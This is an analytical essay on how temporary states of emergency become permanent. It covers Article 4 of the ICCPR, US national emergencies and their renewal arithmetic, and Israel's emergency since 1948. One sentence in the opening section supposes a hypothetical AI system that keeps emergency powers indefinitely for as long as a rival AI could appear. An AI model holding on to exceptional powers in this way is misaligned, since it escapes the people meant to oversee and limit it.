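# Permanent states of emergency and the normalization of exceptional powers

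## What a state of emergency is and when it becomes permanent

A state of emergency is a legal condition, usually declared, in which a government may use powers it does not have under ordinary law. These emergency powers include detention without trial, censorship and the freezing of assets. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of state practice for the International Law Association, documents their use in wars, coups, epidemics and financial crises, after floods, against terrorism and organised crime, and, more recently, to stop migrants at a border.

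Most legal systems treat a state of emergency as a short interruption. Yet Israel has been under one since 1948, and Egypt was under one from 1981 to 2012. In the United States, President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran, and it is still in force. These are permanent emergencies, meaning ones that the authorities renew or leave in force with no realistic prospect of an end.

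How do emergency powers that are justified as temporary become permanent, and can any rule force them to end? Lawyers and political scientists have mostly studied this question country by country. The German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben approached it through the "state of exception", their term for the suspension of law by the authority that the law establishes. The question also applies to a hypothetical AI system with a mandate to uphold a minimal framework of rules. Such a system might keep its emergency powers for as long as a rival AI could appear.

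### The bargain behind emergency powers

Emergency powers rest on a bargain in which the public or its representatives let the government do things the law normally forbids, and the government in return uses the extra power only to overcome the danger and gives it up once normal law can work again. *Emergency's Challenges* (Oren Gross, 2020) traces this bargain to what Gross calls an assumption of separation, the belief that a clear line divides normal times from times of exceptional danger, so that harsh measures stay confined to the dangerous times. On this view, an emergency is a bridge between the normality before a crisis and the normality after it, and it must be brief and leave no substantial permanent effects.

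The usual model for a state of emergency is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. When the city faced an invasion or a revolt, a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator to carry out one task. The dictator had to step down when the task was done or after six months, whichever came first. By custom the consul chose someone other than himself, so the official who judged that an emergency existed did not gain the powers that came with it. Machiavelli defended the office in the *Discourses on Livy*, in a chapter cited by the political theorist Bernard Manin (2015), arguing that its fixed term and narrow task made it safe. Sulla and then Julius Caesar later held the title without the six-month limit, and the republic fell not long afterward.

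Leandro Despouy, who reported on emergencies for the United Nations (1997), welcomed the growing acceptance of the state of emergency as an institution of the rule of law that has to satisfy conditions like any other. He did so because he had described situations that fell outside the humanitarian law conventions, where the worst abuses met no legal check. His account gives a reason to doubt that a state protects anyone by refusing to write emergency powers into law for fear of legitimising them.

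### What international law requires

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, contains the most widely applicable set of conditions. It permits derogation, a state's formal suspension of some of its human rights duties during an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the article in detail in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001).

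Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may derogate from (suspend) some of its obligations only if a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the state has officially proclaimed a state of emergency under its own constitution and laws. Even an armed conflict justifies derogation only if, and to the extent that, it threatens the nation's life. The UN Human Rights Committee considers derogation generally unnecessary for a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident, because the treaty already lets states restrict movement and assembly in normal times. A state that derogates must immediately notify the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, of the provisions it has suspended and its reasons. It must notify them again if it extends the emergency and when it ends the derogation.

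A valid proclamation does not make everything done under it lawful. Article 4 allows only measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", and the committee applies this test to the length of the emergency, the territory it covers and the powers it activates. The government must justify the declaration and, separately, each measure. In a case that Binder and colleagues cite, judges in Britain's House of Lords drew the same distinction after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They accepted that an emergency existed but held that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was a disproportionate response.

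Article 4 lists the rights that a state may never suspend: the right to life; freedom from torture, slavery and imprisonment for debt; the ban on retroactive criminal law; recognition as a person before the law; and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee reads further protections into the treaty, including humane treatment of prisoners, bans on hostage-taking and unacknowledged detention, and a detainee's right to have a court decide without delay whether the detention is lawful. Of these additions, the right to court review matters most in long emergencies, because detention without trial is one of the powers that governments keep longest, and a detainee with no access to a judge cannot contest it.

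Derogating measures must be temporary, and the committee holds that a state's main aim must be the return to normality. But Article 4 sets no maximum term. The permitted length depends on the threat, so a forty-year-old emergency does not breach the treaty by its age alone. The government must still show that the life of the nation has been in danger throughout and that each measure is still needed, which becomes harder the longer the emergency lasts.

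Few governments make that case before an international body. Binder and colleagues found that states declare far more emergencies at home than they report abroad. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most states, including many with very drastic measures, filed no derogation. Of the ten that derogated from the American Convention on Human Rights, only four also notified the United Nations. A state that gives no notice has no right to derogate and remains bound by all its obligations. But human rights bodies still take the crisis into account when they judge whether a restriction was proportionate, which in practice reduces the consequences of not giving notice.

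### How an emergency becomes permanent

In 1982 the French jurist Nicole Questiaux completed a study of states of emergency for a UN human rights sub-commission, and later typologies build on it. Questiaux took as a reference model an emergency that is declared, notified, limited and short, then catalogued how real ones depart from it. Some governments declare an emergency but notify nobody, while others use the powers without declaring one. An emergency may become permanent because it is repeatedly extended or has no time limit. It may become complex as decrees accumulate, with new ones issued to regularise those before them. A regime may also institutionalise its emergency by building the exceptional powers into a lasting legal order. Gross treats the permanent, complex and undeclared kinds as related and explains how one contributes to another. Once officials and courts are used to working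 with the accumulated emergency rules, the ordinary legal supports weaken and returning to them becomes harder.

This catalogue reduces to three forms of permanence. The most visible is formal renewal, in which the declaration stays in force or the authorities extend it whenever it is about to lapse. Besides Israel, Binder and colleagues list Syria, where an emergency lasted from 1963 to 2011, and Colombia, which was under one almost continuously between 1945 and 1995. Formal renewal at least leaves a public record, so anyone can find out that the emergency exists and when the next decision is due.

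Emergency practices leave much less of a formal record when no emergency is declared. In the Second Chechen War, from 1999 to 2009, Russia neither declared an emergency nor notified a derogation, and fought the war as a counter-terrorist operation under ordinary statutes. Nigeria did declare an emergency in three north-eastern states in 2013, during its war with the armed group Boko Haram, but the House of Representatives refused to extend it in November 2014. According to a US State Department report that Binder and colleagues quote, the lapse had little or no effect on daily operations there. Cases like these suggest that an emergency can continue in practice after its legal basis has gone.

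In the remaining form, the declaration ends but a statute moves some of the emergency powers into ordinary law, as happened in France in 2017. Gross reports that Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, newly appointed that year as the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, made this practice and the spread of permanent emergencies the first concern of her mandate. Both are examples of normalization, the process by which exceptional powers come to be used and accepted as ordinary, whether or not an emergency is still declared.

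Scholars disagree about whether powers in ordinary law still amount to an emergency. Binder and colleagues count them as a de facto emergency when they expand the executive's power at the expense of the legislature or the courts. The International Law Association's 1988 classification depended on whether a real crisis existed. It distinguished governments that face a crisis without declaring one from governments that use the same methods with no crisis, which it called ordinary repression. Binder and colleagues keep those categories as ideal types but find that practice over the past three decades has blurred them. Their definition is broad, however. A parliament may decide after full debate that the police need a new power, and calling every such law an emergency makes the term meaningless. The better evidence of normalization is whether the government first obtained the power by promising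 that it would be temporary.

Length is only one measure of how far an emergency has spread. In *Endless Emergency* (2007), a study of Egypt, the legal scholar Sadiq Reza distinguished three dimensions: an emergency's duration, the scope of the powers in use and the people whom the authorities target with them. Türkiye's emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 lasted only two years, but it was very broad in scope and targets, and many of its effects had no end date. According to Binder and colleagues, the government used those two years to issue 32 emergency decrees, dismiss 125,678 people from public service, close more than 4,000 institutions, including schools, hospitals, unions and media outlets, and make about 1,000 permanent amendments to national laws. The American emergency of 1979, by contrast, has lasted decades but is aimed mainly at the assets and dealings of one foreign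 country. In Sudan, during the pandemic, the transitional government declared a health emergency without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required, and adopted a programme of economic liberalisation alongside its health measures.

### When the danger lasts and when it has passed

A state of emergency can last because the danger continues, or it can remain in force after the danger has passed. These situations call for different responses, but critics of permanent emergencies often treat them as the same. Ukraine notified a derogation after the Russian invasion of February 2022, with curfews, controls on movement and powers to seize property. While such a war continues, the length of the emergency is not evidence of abuse. Algeria, however, declared an emergency in 1992, as a civil war began, and lifted it only in 2011, years after the worst of the fighting and under pressure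 from street protests. Paraguay's lasted from 1954 to 1989, exactly as long as Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship, which suggests that it was tied to his rule rather than to any threat.

When a state of emergency has outlasted the danger, a rule requiring a new decision on a fixed date may end it, because someone then has to defend it in public. If the danger persists, the rule will mostly lead to another renewal, perhaps rightly.

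It can be hard to tell a temporary emergency from a permanent one. Floods recede and invading armies withdraw, but terrorism has no such end. Manin distinguishes between using exceptional institutions against a single attack and using them against terrorism as a whole. Only the single attack is the kind of acute crisis for which the Roman model was built. Gross adds that nobody has managed to define "emergency" in advance, which leaves the judgment largely to the government that holds the powers. Quiet years don't prove that the emergency is over, because a government can credit the calm to the disputed powers.

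Urgency offers a partial way out of this difficulty. An emergency, in the ordinary sense that Gross describes, is urgent as well as dangerous, so it requires action before there is time to deliberate. Such urgency seldom lasts for decades, though danger can. A parliament that has faced a threat for ten years has had time to debate it and to write ordinary laws to address it, subject to ordinary review by the courts. The case for bypassing the legislature therefore weakens with time even if the threat does not. A government may reply that a persistent enemy keeps launching sudden new attacks. This is true of some conflicts, but it better supports a short emergency after each attack than a single emergency that never ends.

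### Detailed rules for starting, weak rules for ending

In 2021, according to a database that Binder and colleagues use, 166 of 180 national constitutions contained an emergency provision, and 123 authorised the suspension of constitutional rights. Such provisions commonly name who may declare an emergency and on what grounds. In the essay *Permanent Emergency*, McCarthy Johnson, a student editor of a law journal at Temple University, argues that drafters have given far less care to how an emergency ends than to how it begins. Johnson calls this the exit problem, and says drafters assumed that normal law would return and created few mechanisms to restore it.

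That broad claim needs qualifying. Attila Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* compares forty constitutions and finds that many regulate emergencies in some detail, while others hardly mention them. Germany's Basic Law, Johnson's own counterexample, distinguishes four kinds of emergency and gives the power to end one primarily to parliament. Many constitutions also contain a sunset clause, which makes a law or power expire on a set date unless renewed. Binder and colleagues cite Brazil, Ecuador, France and Egypt as examples.

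The typical constitution does address how long an emergency may last, but it usually lacks a strong exit rule, one that ends an emergency, or makes it harder to renew, without waiting for the government to decide. A sunset clause is a weak exit rule. It requires those who want to prolong the emergency to act, but this is easy when the government has the votes for an extension, and Gross observes that parliaments with formal power over renewal have often been rubber stamps.

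## Renewal by default: national emergencies in the United States

Under American law, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, but this limit has not kept emergencies short. By June 2026 about fifty were in force, the oldest declared by President Carter in 1979, and very few emergencies had ever ended by expiring.

### The emergencies that Congress found in 1973

The sunset clause comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA). In 1973 a special Senate committee led by the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias reported that four presidential emergencies were still in force because nobody had ended them. They concerned the banking crisis of 1933, the Korean War from 1950, a postal workers' strike in 1970 that lasted about a week, and inflation in 1971, according to GlyphSignal's encyclopedia article *National Emergencies Act*.

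The committee counted some 470 provisions of federal law that these declarations kept available, including powers to seize property, take over transport and communications, and restrict travel. A president could use them regardless of the original crisis. The Kennedy administration froze Cuban assets in 1963 under the emergency President Truman had declared during the Korean War. The courts had limited particular uses of power but not the declarations themselves. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

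Congress responded with two statutes. The NEA ended most of the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, effective September 1978, and set rules for new ones. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gave presidents economic powers for peacetime emergencies, powers they had previously drawn from a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. The United States then went fourteen months without a national emergency, though Congress allowed some older embargoes to continue. On November 14, 1979, Carter used IEEPA for the first time, against Iran. The country has been under at least one emergency ever since (Little 2025).

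### From declaration to renewal

To start an emergency, the president signs a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The National Emergencies Act does not define a national emergency, so the president decides what counts as one. The act requires the president to name the statutes whose powers the government will use. This requirement was the main answer to the problem of 1973, when one declaration had made the powers in every emergency statute available at once. But the president may add statutes in later orders.

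Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to powers set out in other statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest and ban transactions with foreign governments, companies and individuals, but only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Other statutes let a president call up reservists, redirect military construction money or control the movement of ships in American waters. Nearly 100 provisions set no condition beyond the declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

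An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. No one has to approve the notice, and it does not have to contain any evidence. Every six months, the president must also report to Congress on what the emergency has cost, and each chamber is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it. For more than forty years neither chamber held such a vote. The act attaches no consequence to a missed review, so the emergency continues.

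The renewal notices are short and give reasons that could hold for decades. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), President Trump renewed the 1979 emergency because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and because the two countries were still carrying out agreements signed in January 1981. In 2024, President Biden renewed the emergency over the September 11 attacks on the grounds that the terrorist threat continued, in a notice reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Trump renewed an emergency over the energy supply in January 2026, and his notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), cited the country's continuing need for reliable and affordable energy, which is a permanent need.

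A president can renew an emergency even when the problem it addresses is easing. In early December 2026, the White House extended an emergency over the global drug trade for another year, though its notice reported that overdose deaths had fallen 14% overall and those from fentanyl had fallen 22%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year*. A single notice can also renew several emergencies. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records that one notice in January 2026 continued emergencies from five separate orders.

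### How Congress lost its majority vote

Congress designed the original NEA so that it could end an emergency without the president's approval, through a concurrent resolution passed by a simple majority in each chamber. The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. The attorney general had decided to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the country, and the House alone had voted to overrule that decision. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning applied to every "legislative veto", including the one in the NEA.

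In 1985 Congress amended the NEA so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Before the amendment, a president needed a majority in one chamber to keep an emergency in force against opposition in Congress. Since then, the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives has been enough.

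The border wall emergency of 2019 shows how much this mattered. Congress had refused most of the money Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so in February he declared an emergency in order to use military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans voting in favor. Under the law as Congress wrote it in 1976, those votes would have ended the emergency after about a month. Trump vetoed the resolution, and in March the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on taking office in January 2021.

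Congress has ended one national emergency by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden had already announced that the emergency would end in May, and he signed the resolution. Bills that would require Congress to approve renewals have so far failed.

### How many emergencies are in force

The fullest public record is *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school. In late June 2026 it contained 91 declarations, of which 38 had ended or lapsed. Six of the other 53 were more than a year old with no renewal listed. The January 2026 notice that AILA recorded had continued four of those six. The other two show no sign of renewal, and the Brennan Center describes one of them as a modification of an earlier order. Excluding both leaves 51 emergencies in force, with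 a median age of 7.8 years.

Forty-six of these 51 emergencies were based on IEEPA. Most of the 46 were sanctions programmes named after a country or an activity, such as Belarus, Yemen, cyberattacks or foreign interference in elections. The five not based on IEEPA concerned the September 11 attacks, the southern border, the energy supply, controls on shipping around Cuba, and controls on vessels linked to Russia.

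Trump declared another emergency in August 2026, bringing the total to 92 declarations. In the second half of the year, the White House also renewed several that were due, including one on transnational criminal organisations and one that restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, among them Chinese AI. If it let none of the others lapse, 52 are now in force. Other counts differ, partly because it is unclear whether an order that widens an existing emergency counts as a new one. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a newsletter article from Trump's first year back in office, gave 48, while PolicyRisk, a reference site, gave about 43 in early 2026.

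Of the 38 emergencies that ended, presidents revoked 32 by order and Congress ended one. Only five expired under the sunset clause, and these look more like oversight or tidying up than decisions that a danger had passed. Carter declared a second emergency over Iran in April 1980 to tighten the sanctions. In January 1981 the government revoked the prohibitions but left the emergency in effect, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president later continued or terminated it. The same is true of the emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic. Another, which protected Russian payments for uranium from old nuclear weapons, expired in June 2013, but President Obama had declared a new emergency covering the same property a year earlier.

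Obama renewed the 1995 Iran emergency for a year on January 13, 2017, a week before leaving office, and Trump did not issue the next notice until March 12, 2018. The Brennan Center concludes that the emergency technically lapsed for two months. That is debatable, because the NEA counts from the anniversary of the declaration, March 15, and on that reading the notice came three days before the deadline. In either case, Trump continued the old emergency and did not declare a new one. It is still separate from the 1979 Iran emergency, as Trump (2026) stated in the renewal notice of that March, so the government has to renew both every year.

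### The arithmetic of renewal

Renewals that each look minor can add up to a very long emergency. Suppose that an emergency has the same chance, *r*, of surviving each yearly decision. It certainly lasts its first year, lasts a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. Its expected life in years is therefore

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

If presidents renewed half of all national emergencies each year, the average emergency would last two years. At a renewal rate of 90% it would last 10 years, and at 97% about 33. When the rate is close to 100%, a small increase makes emergencies last much longer, though renewal rates of 90% and 97% would look much alike in any single year.

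The Brennan Center's dates allow an estimate of the renewal rate, *r*. By June 2026, the emergencies on its list had been in force for about 870 years in total, and 38 had ended. Dividing 38 by 870 gives a yearly chance of ending of about 4.4%, so *r* is close to 96% and an emergency's expected life is about 23 years.

This figure probably understates how long the emergencies last. In at least five of the 38 endings, a new emergency replaced the old one. For instance, President Clinton's November 1994 emergency over weapons of mass destruction replaced one declared in 1990 and another declared six weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 1993. The 1994 emergency is still in force. Excluding those five endings raises the expected life to about 26 years.

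The recent record is more lopsided. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 emergencies in effect on February 1, 2019 (reported in Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Twenty-six of them were still in force in June 2026, which implies an annual renewal rate of about 98% and an expected life of roughly 50 years. The four that ended concerned Burundi, Zimbabwe, Syria and terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process. For the last two, an overlapping emergency stayed in force.

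A constant rate is a simplification, because emergencies that are easy to end tend to end early, and those that remain are the most likely to be renewed. That may explain why the 2019 group has lasted better than the list as a whole. The estimate also does not measure whether the renewals were justified. North Korea still has nuclear weapons, and an emergency over them might deserve renewal every year. But a review that ends in renewal 96% of the time does little to separate emergencies that are still needed from those that are not.

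The number of emergencies in force depends on how often presidents declare them as well as how long they last. From November 1979 to January 2025, presidents declared fewer than two a year. If each lasted 23 years, that pace would give a long-run total of about 40, roughly the number Little reports for the start of Trump's second term. Trump has since declared more than six a year. If that pace continued and the new emergencies lasted as long as the old ones, the total would eventually approach 150.

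### Tariffs, the courts and the House calendar

Trump declared nine emergencies between January and July 2025, two in January 2026 and one that August. By June 2025 he was already declaring them faster than any previous president, NPR reported (Lonsdorf, 2025, *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president*). He used several to pursue policies that Congress would normally have to approve. In February 2025 he became the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs, putting them on goods from Canada, Mexico and China and saying those countries had failed to stop the flow of drugs or migrants. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and put tariffs on most of the world. In July he declared an emergency over the actions of Brazil's government and again imposed tariffs.

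The NEA gives any resolution to end an emergency a fast track, which should have brought these emergencies to a vote. A committee has fifteen calendar days to report the resolution, and the chamber must then vote within three. This worked in the Senate, which voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the Canadian emergency. The Republican majority in the House had already blocked this procedure in March by adopting a rule that no day for the rest of the year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions on the February emergencies. The fifteen days could therefore never pass, and no member had to vote for or against the tariffs. The House did the same for the trade-deficit emergency and later extended the block into 2026. In February 2026 a few Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat a further extension, and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, far short of the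 two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that same month, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. IEEPA allows a president to "regulate" imports, but the Court rejected the administration's reading that this included a power to tax them. On February 20 Trump signed an order ending the IEEPA tariffs.

The emergencies remained in force after the tariffs ended. On March 24, Trump continued the trade-deficit emergency for another year in a Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices That Contribute* (2026). The Canadian, Mexican and Chinese emergencies, which he had renewed in January, were still on the Brennan Center's list in June. *US Extends Brazil Emergency, Keeping Tariffs on Imports* (Mann, 2026) reported that the White House extended the Brazilian emergency in July until at least July 30, 2027. Its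 headline is misleading about the tariffs, since the IEEPA duties on Brazil had ended five months earlier, but the renewal did keep the power to freeze assets and ban transactions.

The emergencies survived because the Court had ruled only on what IEEPA permits, not on whether an emergency existed. As Diamond explains, judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question they should not decide. They can still strike down an action that exceeds the statute, as they did in 2023 with Biden's use of the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt. This approach gives little protection where the statute sets no limits. Trump used the energy emergency to waive restrictions in the Defense Production Act, a law on directing investment into domestic industry, and that waiver requires only that a national emergency exist.

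On August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency over the electricity grid, again under IEEPA. According to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, the order lets the secretary of energy block purchases of foreign-made electrical equipment and impose conditions on equipment already installed, because a foreign government might have hidden digital access to it. Trump had declared an emergency over the same grid in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for ninety days in January 2021, and nobody appears to have renewed or terminated it afterwards. Ending an emergency does not remove the president's power to declare it again. Biden ended the border emergency and one that imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and Trump declared both again in early 2025.

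Two weeks after the grid order, Trump renewed the emergency over the September 11 attacks for the twenty-fifth year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). Unlike most of the others, this emergency has nothing to do with sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019) lists the statutes it activates, which are mostly about military personnel. They let the president call reservists to active duty and set aside the usual limits on the number of officers. Four presidents have kept those powers available during and since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

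### Sanctions and powers in reserve

Defenders of this system usually argue that the word "emergency" makes it sound worse than it is. Nine in ten of the emergencies in force rest on IEEPA, and most of those freeze the assets of particular foreigners and forbid Americans to do business with them. The emergency over South Sudan, for example, puts no American under curfew. On this view, Congress decided in 1977 that a president should declare an emergency before imposing sanctions, and the declaration has since become a formality. Diamond, a critic of Trump's emergencies, accepts that presidents of both parties have long used IEEPA as a "standard tool of foreign policy", and that until 2025 they seldom stretched the other emergency statutes.

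The defence is largely right that American emergencies have little effect on daily life, and it would be wrong to equate fifty of them with fifty Egyptian ones. It holds less well for Americans affected by sanctions orders. In 2006 the Treasury, acting without a warrant under the sanctions emergency of September 2001, froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity had financed terrorism. In 2009 a federal court held that the freeze had violated the charity's constitutional rights.

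Critics reply that an emergency declared for one purpose can later serve another without a new declaration, because a president can add statutes to it by order. The Brennan Center lists several examples. In December 2021 Biden declared the drug-trade emergency to impose sanctions on foreign traffickers, and in April 2023 he relied on it for authority to call up military reservists. Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015 to freeze the property of certain people and bar them from the United States. Ten years later Trump used it to authorise tariffs on any country that bought Venezuelan oil.

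It is unclear how much a standing emergency adds to a president's power, since a president without a suitable one can declare it the same day. A standing emergency mainly spares the president from publicly announcing a new crisis and giving reasons for it. That public step has some value, because it led Congress to vote on the border wall in 2019. But the greater danger to domestic liberty is that presidents can declare emergencies so easily and that some of the statutes contain so few limits. Within a year of the energy emergency's declaration, Diamond reported, federal agencies had used it to keep coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews, while the same administration was obstructing wind power. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any earlier president this century had issued in a full four or eight years.

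Emergencies that support sanctions last as long as they do more because of how Congress wrote the law than because presidents want power. An asset freeze under IEEPA generally lasts only as long as the emergency behind it, so a president who wants to keep sanctions on a foreign militia leader must certify every year that the country still faces an unusual and extraordinary threat, even when the threat is no longer unusual or extraordinary.

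## Laws that need the emergency to continue: Israel since 1948

American presidents renew sanctions emergencies partly because the asset freezes would lapse without them. Israel has the same problem on a larger scale. Its state of emergency, now in its seventy-ninth year, has supported detention without trial and rules on strikes, teenage workers, shipping and the supply of goods. These are dependent laws, statutes or orders that are valid only during a state of emergency. If the Knesset, Israel's parliament, ended the emergency, it would also end every remaining dependent law, including those it wanted to keep.

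### From the 1948 ordinance to the Basic Law

Israel declared the emergency in May 1948, within days of independence, while it was at war with its Arab neighbours. It did so under section 9 of the Law and Administration Ordinance, one of the new state's first laws. The declaration had no end date, so nobody had to renew it for more than forty years.

The Knesset first put a time limit on declared emergencies in 1992, in Basic Law: The Government, one of the statutes that serve Israel in place of a single written constitution. The current rules are in sections 38 and 39. Under section 38, the Knesset may declare an emergency for up to a year, make new declarations without limit, and revoke a declaration at any time. The leading case on these rules is *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. Knesset* (2012), decided by the Supreme Court sitting as the High Court of Justice, which reviews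 state action. Justice Elyakim Rubinstein, who wrote the main opinion, called the one-year limit "a conceptual statement that expresses hope".

The government can declare an emergency itself if the matter is too urgent to wait for the Knesset to meet. That declaration lapses after seven days unless at least 61 of the Knesset's 120 members approve it. Section 38 sets no such threshold when the Knesset acts on its own authority, so a majority of the members who attend can extend the existing emergency.

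Section 39 lets the government make emergency regulations, which can override statutes. The regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them, and they may not impose retroactive punishment or stop people from going to court. A regulation may change the statute a ruling is based on, but section 39 gives the government no general power to ignore court rulings. JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year*, a news report on the 2024 renewal, therefore goes too far when it lists suspending Supreme Court rulings among the government's powers.

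### How dependent laws block the exit

According to the High Court of Justice, the declaration allows the government to make emergency regulations and keeps the dependent laws valid. Most public criticism concerns the power to make regulations, but the dependent laws do more to explain why the emergency has lasted so long.

The most important law in the case that depended on the declaration of emergency was the Commodities and Services (Control) Law of 1957. Ministers used it to issue binding orders on trade and supply, and to order strikers in essential public services back to work. Other dependent laws let the authorities search people and control ships. The state's lawyers also reported work on the emergency provisions of laws on youth labour, apprenticeships, annual leave, firearms and the call-up of equipment for the army. Some of these subjects, such as the employment of teenagers,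 have very little connection with war.

If a majority of the Knesset decided the danger had passed, it could revoke the declaration in a single vote, but every law that depends on the declaration would lose its force at once. A member who wanted to end detention without trial but keep the power to halt a strike in an essential service would first have to pass an ordinary law on strikes. Other members would want to save other laws. The Knesset could safely end the emergency only after replacing every law it wanted to keep, so the timing would depend on the ministry that took longest to prepare its replacements.

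Ministries have little reason to hurry to replace their emergency orders with ordinary legislation. The orders work just as well, and replacing them means drafting a bill, negotiating with the affected industries and taking the bill through three readings. Renewing the emergency takes one vote and keeps everything that depends on it in force. Officials can therefore agree that the arrangement is wrong and still recommend extending it every year.

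Some laws were tied to the state of emergency as a safeguard. The Emergency Powers (Detention) Law of 1979 replaced harsher detention rules inherited from British rule, and its first section limited the new power to periods of declared emergency. That would have been a real limit if emergencies were rare, but Israel's had already lasted more than thirty years, and the condition gave the government one more reason to keep the emergency in force.

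Not all of Israel's emergency law depends on the declaration. The British authorities issued the Defence (Emergency) Regulations in 1945, and Israel absorbed them into its own law in 1948. They cover military courts, censorship, deportation and the seizure of property. Despite their name, they have the status of primary legislation and remain valid whether or not an emergency is declared. Ending the emergency would void some minor economic orders while leaving some of the most severe security powers in place.

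### Thirteen years before the Supreme Court

The Association for Civil Rights in Israel petitioned the court in 1999 to strike down the declaration then in force. It argued that Israel's situation was not extreme enough to justify an emergency, and that the declaration steadily damaged the rule of law, the separation of powers and basic rights. It said emergency legislation should let the authorities quickly adopt limited measures for a specific situation until the danger passes, but Israel's had become a continuous and unrestrained way of governing.

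The Knesset's lawyers defended the declaration but not the laws that had come to depend on it. They pointed to the safeguards in section 38 and the courts' power of review, and said the government was already reducing its reliance on emergency legislation so that the emergency could one day end. The two sides agreed from the beginning that the dependent laws had to be separated from the emergency, but disagreed about whether the emergency could end before this was done.

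In October 1999 the court ordered the state to justify the declaration and to report on its legislative progress. A year later it asked for a work plan and a timetable within ninety days. The state supplied an update but no detailed plan. By then the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising with many attacks on Israeli civilians, had weakened the petition's claim that Israel faced no extreme danger. In March 2003 the judges raised the possibility of dismissing the case, but the association refused to drop it and filed an amended petition that July.

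In its May 2004 reply, the state made its most important argument, that revoking the declaration would create a legal vacuum and leave the authorities without the means to respond to a rising wave of terrorism. This fear was reasonable as long as detention and search powers depended on the declaration. But the state itself would have been responsible for the vacuum, since the Knesset had been free to pass independent laws on these subjects for more than fifty years. The Knesset's inaction also strengthened the argument, because each law it failed to replace added to the harm that revocation would cause.

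The court tried to keep pressure on the state without ruling. In August 2006 it said it would neither dismiss the petition nor decide it, because the war on terror continued but the state had also used the emergency for laws it could have replaced long before. It adjourned for six months and asked for further reports. In all, it held twelve hearings and issued more than thirty decisions. The government set up a task force in 2009 to supervise the work.

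In February 2012 the association asked the court to avoid the vacuum by revoking the declaration but delaying the effect for six months, so that the Knesset could pass whatever replacements it needed. This would have set a deadline for what had been an open-ended promise. The court recorded the request in its judgment but didn't explain why a delayed revocation would have been dangerous.

The court dismissed the petition in May 2012, holding that the petition had served its purpose "although, indeed, the work has not been completed". Rubinstein reasoned mainly that Israel still faced real threats, including Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran, and could not give up necessary emergency powers, and that judges were poorly placed to second-guess the government on a changing security situation. Courts often defer to governments in this way in emergency cases. But he found no justification for using the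 declaration where the country needed ordinary, up-to-date legislation, and he called the pace of change unsatisfactory.

Dorit Beinisch, the court's recently retired president, concurred. She wrote that the judges had found it practical to separate the declaration from the laws that depended on it, and that those laws were being separated "too little and too slowly". The distinction is sound, but it did not solve the problem, because a declaration that is valid because of Hezbollah's rockets also keeps alive an unrelated order on trade. By upholding the declaration, the court left in force the laws it had just criticised. It told the association that it could return to court if progress stopped.

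### What the Knesset has replaced

The case helped reduce the number of orders in force under the 1957 commodities law from 160 when it began to 69 by November 2011. The government had rescinded 91 orders, about seven a year, and expected to revoke dozens more soon. At the same average pace, it would have revoked the last order in about 2021, more than twenty years after the petition.

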